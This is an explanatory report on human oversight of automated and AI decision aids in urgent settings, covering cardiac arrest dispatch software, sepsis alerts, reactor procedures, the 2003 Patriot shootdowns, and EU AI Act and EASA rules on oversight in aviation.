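When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from what a bystander says, then talk the bystander through chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that listens to emergency calls. It turns the speech into text, estimates every second how likely a cardiac arrest is, and alerts the dispatcher on screen if the estimate passes a threshold.

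*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared the software with the dispatchers on 169,049 calls, 1,110 of which concerned a cardiac arrest.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly identified as such | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

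The software missed fewer cardiac arrests, but more than four in five of its alerts were false, mainly because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls.

The trial then tested whether the alerts helped. Each time the software suspected a cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Random assignment makes this comparison much stronger than the before-and-after figures in the Polish colonoscopy study. In the 654 confirmed cases analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

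This is partly because the software and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same cases. The trial included only calls in which the software had detected the cardiac arrest, and these were apparently easier than average, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their figures, runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit.

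The alerts also came late. On average, the software raised one about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, and by then many dispatchers were probably close to recognising it themselves.

Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests even though the alert was on their screens. They had good reason to doubt the alerts, because many were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher could not see which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more. The servers were also too small and left a quarter of calls unprocessed, so dispatchers could not treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

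Recognition is also only the first step towards saving the patient. Dispatchers began giving instructions for chest compressions in 65% of cases with the alert and 62% without it. A caller may also be unable to reach the patient or unwilling to start compressions. The trial was not designed to measure survival.

Requiring dispatchers to obey every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups in the trial, but it would also have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That increase of only 2.7% in urgent dispatches seems worthwhile if the service has ambulances to spare, but not if other patients have to wait. A less demanding rule would have the dispatcher ask again, after every alert, whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. This would take a few seconds and give the dispatcher new evidence that does not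 come from the software.

Like the general experiments on AI advice, the trial shows that people given a more sensitive aid can fail to match it. Its results also resemble the FAA's recordings of conflict alerts, in which controllers had often acted before the alert. In both settings, an alert's accuracy matters less than how often it gives operators new information early enough for them to use it.

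### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It can kill within days, and early antibiotics help. Staff usually have hours to act, so a nurse who gets an alert can examine the patient and order a blood test before anyone decides on treatment.

The software company Epic released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 on a standard measure, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

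Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to show when a patient became ill. An alert that comes after a doctor has started treatment can look accurate in such data even if it is useless.

The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts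 for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The best threshold also differed greatly between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour but had no blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out.

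Even these results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to do both. The overall rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

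*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care and found that only three had measured what happened to treatment or patients. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, the alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the median wait for antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

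The same review describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which an alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median time alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. The trial cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist, but the pharmacist plausibly mattered a great deal, because a pharmacist who gets the alert can start preparing the drug even if a busy doctor has not yet acted on it.

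The strongest evidence on deaths comes from SCREEN, a large trial that Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Forty-five wards in five hospitals switched on an electronic alert in a random order, five wards at a time (*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*). Until a ward's turn came, the software ran in the background and staff did not see its alerts. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

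This is a large effect for an on-screen message. Some of the wards treated COVID-19 patients during the trial, so the result depends on how well the analysis corrected for changes over time. The alert used a simple score rather than machine learning. The score was based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, all of which a nurse can check at the bedside.

Another often-quoted result, from a study of a machine-learning system called TREWS, is weaker than it looks. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts staff did not confirm in that time. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Staff may have responded faster when the case was clear or the ward was quiet, and either could improve survival by itself.

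The sepsis trials suggest that operators will not necessarily ignore a system whose alerts are mostly false, and that such a system can save lives provided that staff have time to check each alert and someone is responsible for acting on it. In aviation, this supports using AI to predict traffic problems half an hour ahead, when a supervisor can still look into them. It provides much less support for alerts that leave a controller one minute to respond.

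### The FDA's treatment of time-critical advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision rather than replace it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

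The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the current guidance on these criteria. Under it, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. Such software therefore counts as a medical device, even if it explains its advice clearly. It is not banned, but it remains under FDA oversight, which can include review before sale.

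The guidance gives pairs of examples that differ mainly in how time-critical the decision is. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts trouble within 24 hours. It also treats advice on chronic back pain more leniently than advice on back pain after an accident. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device.

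The FDA published an earlier version on 6 January and reissued it three weeks later to remove leftover wording. The 2022 guidance had treated urgency as part of the third criterion, on whether the software merely supports a decision. FDA staff confirmed at a town hall in March, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that urgency now counts only under the fourth. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), considers the overall approach unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

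That gap matters because the time available varies so much. A dispatcher on a cardiac arrest call has seconds. At the four health systems, the median time between a correct sepsis alert and staff recognising the illness ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. In that time, a doctor could read a short explanation and check it against the patient's chart. The FDA treats both kinds of software as urgent. This cautious approach may be too strict for some sepsis tools, but a doctor with 20 other patients may not have hours to spend on one alert.

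The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, and cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by the engineer Mary Cummings. The evidence is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made people rely on the AI only slightly more, and the Copenhagen dispatchers, who also had little time, mostly carried on as they would have without the alert. The FDA's main argument doesn't depend on automation bias, because if nobody has time to check the advice, someone has to check the system beforehand, whether people tend to trust it too much or too little.

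Aviation regulators reached the same conclusion about resolution advisories, but they also require pilots to follow those advisories. In its guidance, the FDA does not tell doctors to follow urgent advice, which is sensible because sepsis alerts are often false.

### Computerised procedures in reactor control rooms

When something goes wrong in a nuclear reactor, the crew follows written emergency procedures. A typical step lists an expected condition in one column, such as pressure above a certain value, and what to do if it is not met in the other. With paper procedures, a supervisor reads the step aloud, an operator reads the instrument and answers, and the supervisor decides which step to go to next. *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) describes procedures as instructions that guide operators in monitoring, decision-making and control, so a computer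 that takes over part of a procedure can affect all three.

The simplest computerised procedures show the text of the paper procedure on a screen. More advanced ones read the plant's sensors, check whether each condition is met and point to the next step. The most advanced can also carry out a series of steps once an operator authorises it. Ulrich et al. (2023) therefore treat computerised procedures as a form of automation, and expect them to become the central interface of new digital control rooms.

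In an evaluation for the NRC published in 1995, Sharolyn Converse compared a computerised procedure manual with paper. Sixteen licensed reactor operators worked in pairs on a scaled-down model of a reactor. Each pair handled one accident with the computer and one with paper. With paper, they made twice as many errors but began responding sooner. They took about the same time to complete the response with either.

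If this result holds in real control rooms, the computer is worth having whenever a slower start does no harm. That would include many reactor accidents, since crews often have many minutes to respond. But the experiment had only eight pairs, so the exact error ratio is uncertain, and it tested a computerised manual that was working properly. As with sensing checklists in aircraft, crews may do worse when the computer has the wrong data.

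Computerised procedures also change how a crew works together. In a study the NRC published in 2002, Emilie Roth and John O'Hara observed operators in a full-scale simulator during the modernisation of a control room. The supervisor no longer needed to ask the other operators for every reading. This gave them more time to watch the plant themselves, but they could also lose track of where the supervisor was in the procedure. Reading steps aloud had incidentally kept everyone informed, so crews had to learn to share that information deliberately.

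The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* sets out, in twelve parts, how the regulator reviews human factors in a control room. Well before designing any screens, the applicant examines earlier operating experience, decides which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and analyses what each human task requires. Later parts cover staffing, procedures, training and tests of the finished design, and the last covers monitoring of crews once the plant is running. NRC staff also compare displays and controls with the detailed criteria in the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*.

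The most useful part of this approach for other industries is its check that operators have enough time to act. Under NRC guidance, if a plant relies on operators to act by hand when a digital safety system fails, the applicant should show that crews have more time than they need, with some margin, and confirm this with crews in a simulator. For example, if a pump must start within 20 minutes and test crews take between 8 and 13 minutes, the slowest crew has 7 minutes to spare. The regulator can then ask whether that would cover a misleading instrument or a missing crew member.

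The 737 MAX did not undergo such a test. Putting ordinary crews through the complete failure, including the alarms, would probably have shown that Boeing's four-second assumption was unrealistic. However, simulator crews expect trouble, so they are likely to respond faster than they would in a real emergency, in reactors as well as in aircraft.

AI for reactor operators is still at an early stage. In 2024, Akshay Dave, Tat Nghia Nguyen and Richard Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory connected a language model to a program that diagnoses equipment faults using the laws of physics. The language model explains the diagnosis and answers the operator's questions. This division of work makes sense because engineers can test the diagnosis separately, but the explanation could still be wrong or incomplete. The researchers demonstrated the method but did not measure whether it helped operators make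 better decisions.

The NRC's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, distinguishes systems that give people insight, systems that collaborate with them, systems that operate under human supervision and fully autonomous ones. The agency expects to examine more autonomous systems more closely. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a system that only advises can be just as dangerous as one that acts if the crew has no time or means to check its advice, as happened with air defence in 2003.

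### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US fighter as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

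The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British account of the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot crew's display showed it as a missile coming straight at them. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, in line with their rules for self-defence, and killed both men on board.

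The crew were free not to fire, and they did make a check. But the computer had already used the missing reply to help classify the aircraft as a missile, so it was not independent evidence that the computer was right. The investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery therefore received no reply, just as it would have received none from an enemy missile.

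The crew lacked information that might have corrected the mistake. The battery could check a second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Without it, the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

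The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The investigators thought they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's training was also too broad, focusing on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms, and it taught them to act fast, fire early and have confidence in the system.

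If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But at the time, waiting would have seemed likely to get them killed if the symbol was correct.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, points to the base rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly, even though only about 1 friendly flight in 20,000 ended in a Patriot shootdown.

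The board found that the system operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and for better sharing of data between air defence units.

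The second set of recommendations probably matters more. The operators who fired on the Tornado would most likely have made the same decision if they had been given another button but the same display. A reliable reply from the aircraft, or a call from someone with a wider view, would have given them a reason to hold fire. The British reviewers asked that every aircraft's identification equipment be checked with a control authority after take-off, so that any fault would be found in time to deal with it.

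### Experiments on identifying targets

Recent experiments suggest that people are easily influenced when they have to identify a target and cannot look again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants a series of images, asked them to decide whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then gave them a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases where it did. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

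In Berger and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, people mostly kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. This may be because a doctor can look at the image again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on, so any second opinion seemed valuable. Holbrook's experiments show a weakness that training would have to overcome, but they don't show how a military crew would behave, because the participants were not soldiers and no real lives were at stake.

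In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to do a similar task, identifying aircraft, some with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If this applies to military crews, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. However, the study did not train anyone, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways.

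The Patriot incidents, like the Air France and 737 MAX accidents, show that operators struggle to correct a system when its bad data also shapes what they see. Aviation's rule of obeying resolution advisories does not transfer to weapons, because a needless climb usually does little harm, while a crew that follows a wrong classification may kill people on its own side. Commanders therefore need to provide an independent means of identification before the battery goes into action, because a crew with one minute left to decide cannot create one.

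## Aviation rules and AI law on human oversight

A law that requires human oversight of AI can still leave operators in the Patriot crew's position, with the power to intervene but not the knowledge or time to use it well. The European Union has gone furthest in trying to address this problem. It has a general law on AI, and EASA has drafted detailed requirements for aviation, but most of these are not yet binding. For now, a manufacturer's obligation to show that a crew can cope comes from older rules on cockpit design and safety assessment, which apply to equipment with or without AI.

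### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a legal class that includes AI safety components in many regulated products. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Makers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out.

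The article then lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do. The table applies the list to a cockpit assistant that recommends a diversion airport.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the cockpit |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | The pilots know that the assistant has no data on recent runway closures, and can see that its fuel figure is wrong |
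| Stay aware of automation bias | The pilots know that people tend to accept the first airport on a list |
| Interpret the output correctly | The pilots know whether "90%" refers to the landing or to the ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The captain chooses another airport |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The pilots turn off the recommendations and keep the map and the landing calculator |

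The item on automation bias is the weakest, because makers only have to enable people to remain aware of it. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid made mistakes, but this did little to protect them from the bias. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for placing this duty mainly on the maker, when automation bias depends partly on the conditions in which people use the system.

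Article 14 sets no minimum time for any of these tasks. An assistant could show all its inputs clearly and still leave the crew only ten seconds to read them. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively", but the article gives no method for working out how much time is enough.

Stopping a system is also harder in some settings than in others. A flight crew can switch off an adviser and keep flying, but a controller who stops a tower assistant that has been carrying out a dozen routine tasks has to take them all back at once. Putting the assistant into its safe state may therefore create a dangerous situation for the controller.

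The right to disregard advice can coexist with aviation's rule that pilots must follow resolution advisories, because being able to disregard advice doesn't mean being permitted to do so at will. If a future collision avoidance system counted as high-risk AI, its designers could leave the pilot in control of the aircraft while the operating rules still required the pilot to comply in all but exceptional cases.

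### How Article 108 brings these requirements into aviation

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to a cockpit assistant or a conflict adviser. Aviation already had its own system of approvals, so lawmakers instead used Article 108 to amend the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security.

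The duty therefore falls on the Commission. A manufacturer will have to meet oversight requirements based on Article 14 only when the Commission or EASA has put them into an aviation rule or made them a condition of approval.

In July 2026 lawmakers widened this duty. The original Article 108 covered six of the Commission's rule-making powers, over airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds seven more, over crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, notes that the lawmakers describe this as a technical correction. The change matters for oversight because the original text required the Commission to consider human oversight when it wrote rules for equipment, but not when it wrote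 rules for many of the people who use it.

The amendment also changed when parts of the AI Act apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* compares the old and new deadlines for high-risk systems.

| What applies | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 108, the Commission's duty in aviation | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk AI, for example in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
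| Requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Detailed aviation rules based on Article 108 | None | None |

Article 108 is thus already in force, but the Act sets no compliance dates for airlines or aircraft manufacturers. The two postponed dates are for sectors where the Act's requirements apply directly.

"Taken into account" is also fairly weak wording. The same amendment is stricter for machinery. By 2 August 2028, new machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. They must also cover the manufacturer's quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, none of which Article 108 mentions. The practical difference is smaller than the legal texts suggest, because aviation has long had its own rules on quality systems and incident reporting.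 But the Commission has more freedom to adapt or soften Article 14 for a cockpit than for a factory robot.

Makers also need to know whether their product is a safety component. Under the new definition, it is one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for convenience or efficiency is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A conflict adviser clearly qualifies. A European tool like SMART would be harder to classify, because its maker could present shorter routes as an efficiency gain. But if bad reroutes could overload a sector, the tool should probably count as a safety component however its maker describes it.

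### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The table combines the scheme in EASA's 2024 concept paper with the description of Level 3 that Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez gave to Halldale.

| Level | What the system does | The human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps people gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Helps people choose a decision or action | Full |
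| 2A, cooperation | Takes decisions and actions as directed, in tasks assigned beforehand | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes decisions and actions under supervision, and can share out tasks with the human as they go | Partial |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts by itself, but a human can override it | Limited |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts by itself, and no human can override it | None |

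A system is at Level 1 if a human makes every decision, however persuasive the system's advice. If the system can make decisions itself, it is at Level 2 when a human oversees it and can intervene in every one of those decisions, and at Level 3 otherwise. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without any direct user or link to a decision.

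Three systems show how the test works. These classifications follow from the definitions and are not EASA's own rulings.

| System | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning predictions of how fast aircraft will climb, used in a controller's trajectory display | 1A | It improves the information, and the controller decides what to do with it |
| FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant that compares options and points out uncertainties | 1B | It helps with the choice itself, but the crew decides |
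| HAIKU's remote tower assistant, which carries out some actions unless the controller vetoes them | 2A | It can act without approval, in tasks assigned beforehand, and the controller can stop each action |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in an EASA competition in September. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the crew can trace its reasoning and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. These claims support a Level 1B classification, but they do not show whether pilots would notice a bad comparison.

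The scheme defines formal authority more clearly than real control. A system could still be called Level 2 if a controller has only two seconds to veto an action, because the controller is formally able to intervene in every decision. The level also appears to be the same whether a system waits for approval or proceeds unless someone objects, although this difference matters a great deal when the operator is busy.

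EASA treats the effect on safety as a separate criterion from the AI's level when it decides how much evidence a maker has to provide, because a higher level does not always mean more danger. A Level 1 adviser that recommends a heading with 30 seconds left could do more harm than a Level 2 assistant that adjusts runway lights.

Mitchell told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve any system at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050. AI is advancing so quickly that developers will probably ask for approval well before those dates.

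### What EASA asks of explanations, people and monitoring

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets objectives for the explanations a system gives its user during operations. An explanation should let the user judge whether a decision or recommendation is appropriate. The amount of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the user should be able to ask for more. The maker also has to decide when each explanation appears, taking into account how urgent the situation is.

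For a conflict adviser, this might mean teaching controllers which kinds of traffic it handles badly before they first use it. The adviser would show one line with its advice, such as the aircraft to turn and the planned distance, and provide the complete calculation after the shift. This fits what controllers said they wanted in interviews and trials.

This flexibility means a maker can use urgency to justify a very short explanation, which leaves the controller less to check. EASA could reasonably respond by demanding more evidence that the advice is right. Its September paper applies this principle to AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such a check. The FDA follows similar reasoning when it keeps urgent medical advice under its oversight.

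EASA wants makers to define who does what and to provide for training, alerts, human override and recovery. For Level 2 systems, the concept paper adds objectives for teamwork. The system should help the human share its picture of the situation, and should be able to ask for a cross-check and respond sensibly when the human rejects a proposal. The last objective is valuable because a controller who rejects a heading still has a conflict to solve, and can solve it faster if the system immediately offers the next-best heading instead of repeating the first.

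EASA's objectives include having the system itself check whether its inputs are still within the conditions it was designed for, and warn the user when they are not. The Air France 447 accident showed why this matters. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in Halldale that an AI system at its limits may stop giving answers, or may invent them without telling the user.

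After approval, organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, look for deviations and keep traceable records. EASA's September paper also asks how they will detect misuse and gradual changes in the data. This monitoring would be more useful if it also covered the operators. A rise in rejected advice could mean the system has got worse, while a fall to almost zero could mean operators have stopped checking it.

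EASA also wants to keep AI out of the most critical functions at first. Aviation software has development assurance levels from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, where an error would have no effect on safety. In the concept paper, EASA expected to approve machine learning only for items below levels A and B, with similar limits for air traffic software, until it had more experience.

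This limit is probably a stronger protection than any of the objectives for explanations, since it does not depend on what an operator notices. However, it does depend on makers classifying their systems correctly, as Boeing failed to do with MCAS on the 737 MAX. If a maker rates an AI adviser's errors as minor because it expects the crew to catch them, the limit will allow systems it was meant to exclude.

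### Which European rules are binding

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the AI Act's requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second would follow in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

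The second proposal will matter more to pilots and controllers because it deals with the rules they work under. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including those on air operations, crew licensing, controller licensing and air traffic services.

EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, in which the human may be at a remote location or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

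| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 108 of the AI Act | In force since 27 July 2026 | The European Commission, when it writes aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting EASA's response to comments in September 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Second proposal, for individual domains | Still to come in September 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Nobody |
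| Special conditions for particular projects | Already in use by 2023 | The applicant for that approval |
| Rules on cockpit design and safety assessment | In force | Applicants for the aircraft or changes concerned |

EASA can turn proposals into requirements for a single product through special conditions, which it can attach to the product's approval when its existing rules do not cover a new technology. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its AI guidance to certification projects in this way. A manufacturer with such a project therefore has to take the concept paper seriously, even though it has no legal force by itself.

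### The United States, ICAO and the United Kingdom

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a regulation. The FAA proposes to work within existing approval processes as far as possible and to introduce AI gradually, starting with uses where errors do less harm. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Unlike EASA, the FAA does not sort systems by authority.

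The FAA also asks developers not to treat AI as a person, because people and organisations are responsible for what a system does. This makes it harder for a company to blame an AI system for a mistake as if it were a crew member.

Europe has more detailed proposals on AI in aviation, but the United States has the larger system in use. The FAA introduced SMART to advise traffic managers without waiting for an AI-specific regulation. The FAA both runs US air traffic control and oversees its safety, through separate offices, so no outside aviation regulator has to approve SMART. This makes published evidence about the system more important.

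ICAO sets the international standards that its member states turn into national law. Its work on AI has so far centred on states discussing the subject and exchanging guidance. For example, EASA submitted its September paper to a conference of Asia-Pacific authorities in Kuala Lumpur, asking them to note its proposals and continue the exchange. It suggested shared terms and questions instead of a single model for everyone. Even shared questions would be useful, because the same cockpit assistant may be used under the rules of dozens of countries.

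The United Kingdom kept much of European aviation law after leaving the EU, but Article 108 does not apply there, and the country has no equivalent of the AI Act. Instead, the government asks existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, including safety, transparency and accountability. The Civil Aviation Authority has built its strategy for AI in aerospace around these principles. This approach is quicker to adapt than a statute, but it gives manufacturers less certainty about what evidence the regulator will accept. British manufacturers that sell to EU airlines will have to satisfy EASA anyway.

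Manufacturers also need an agreed method for developing and verifying products that contain machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, have been developing one together, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard was still in preparation when EASA published its concept paper in March 2024, and EASA planned to complete its own guidance partly on the basis of such standards. A standard of this kind can help show that a learned component does what its designers intended, but not that a tired controller will notice when it does not.

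### How approval tests the human role

The most useful rule on human oversight in the cockpit is 25.1302, although it does not mention AI. EASA and the FAA each have a version for large aeroplanes, covering equipment that the flight crew uses. The equipment must give the crew the controls and information they need, in a clear form and in time for their tasks. It must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage their own errors.

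A manufacturer can show this with design descriptions, comparisons with older equipment, and tests in mock-ups, simulators or flight. Regulators examine equipment more closely when it is new, complex or closely connected to other systems. An AI adviser that draws on weather, fuel and fault data would be all three. Predictability may be the hardest requirement for it to meet, because a learned system can respond very differently to two situations that look alike to a pilot.

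A separate rule, 25.1309, covers the effects of failures. Under the accompanying guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose an AI adviser gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 flight hours, and a crew that followed it would crash. To meet the target, crews would have to catch all but 1 in 10,000 of these errors.

No simulator study could show that. If a share *p* of crews would miss the error, the number of crews who must all catch it before testers can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than a given limit is

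*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Highest acceptable share of crews who miss the error | Crews needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Simulations can therefore expose bad designs and show that an oversight task is feasible, but they cannot justify making a human the only defence against a catastrophic error. Engineers have to make dangerous advice much rarer, or add an independent check that does not rely on the same data.

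Traditional safety assessment avoided this problem. FAA guidance from 1988 treated the probability of crew error as something nobody could usefully calculate, and it let manufacturers assume that the crew would always respond correctly if a failure was recognisable and the response did not create too much work. The 737 MAX accidents showed how unsafe this assumption can be. It would be even less safe for wrong AI advice, which may come with no sign of failure.

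In Europe, an air traffic service provider has to assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", which the regulation defines as the combination of procedures, people and equipment. The provider identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and specifies how it will check after the change that the service still meets them. The authority can review the assessment before the change takes effect.

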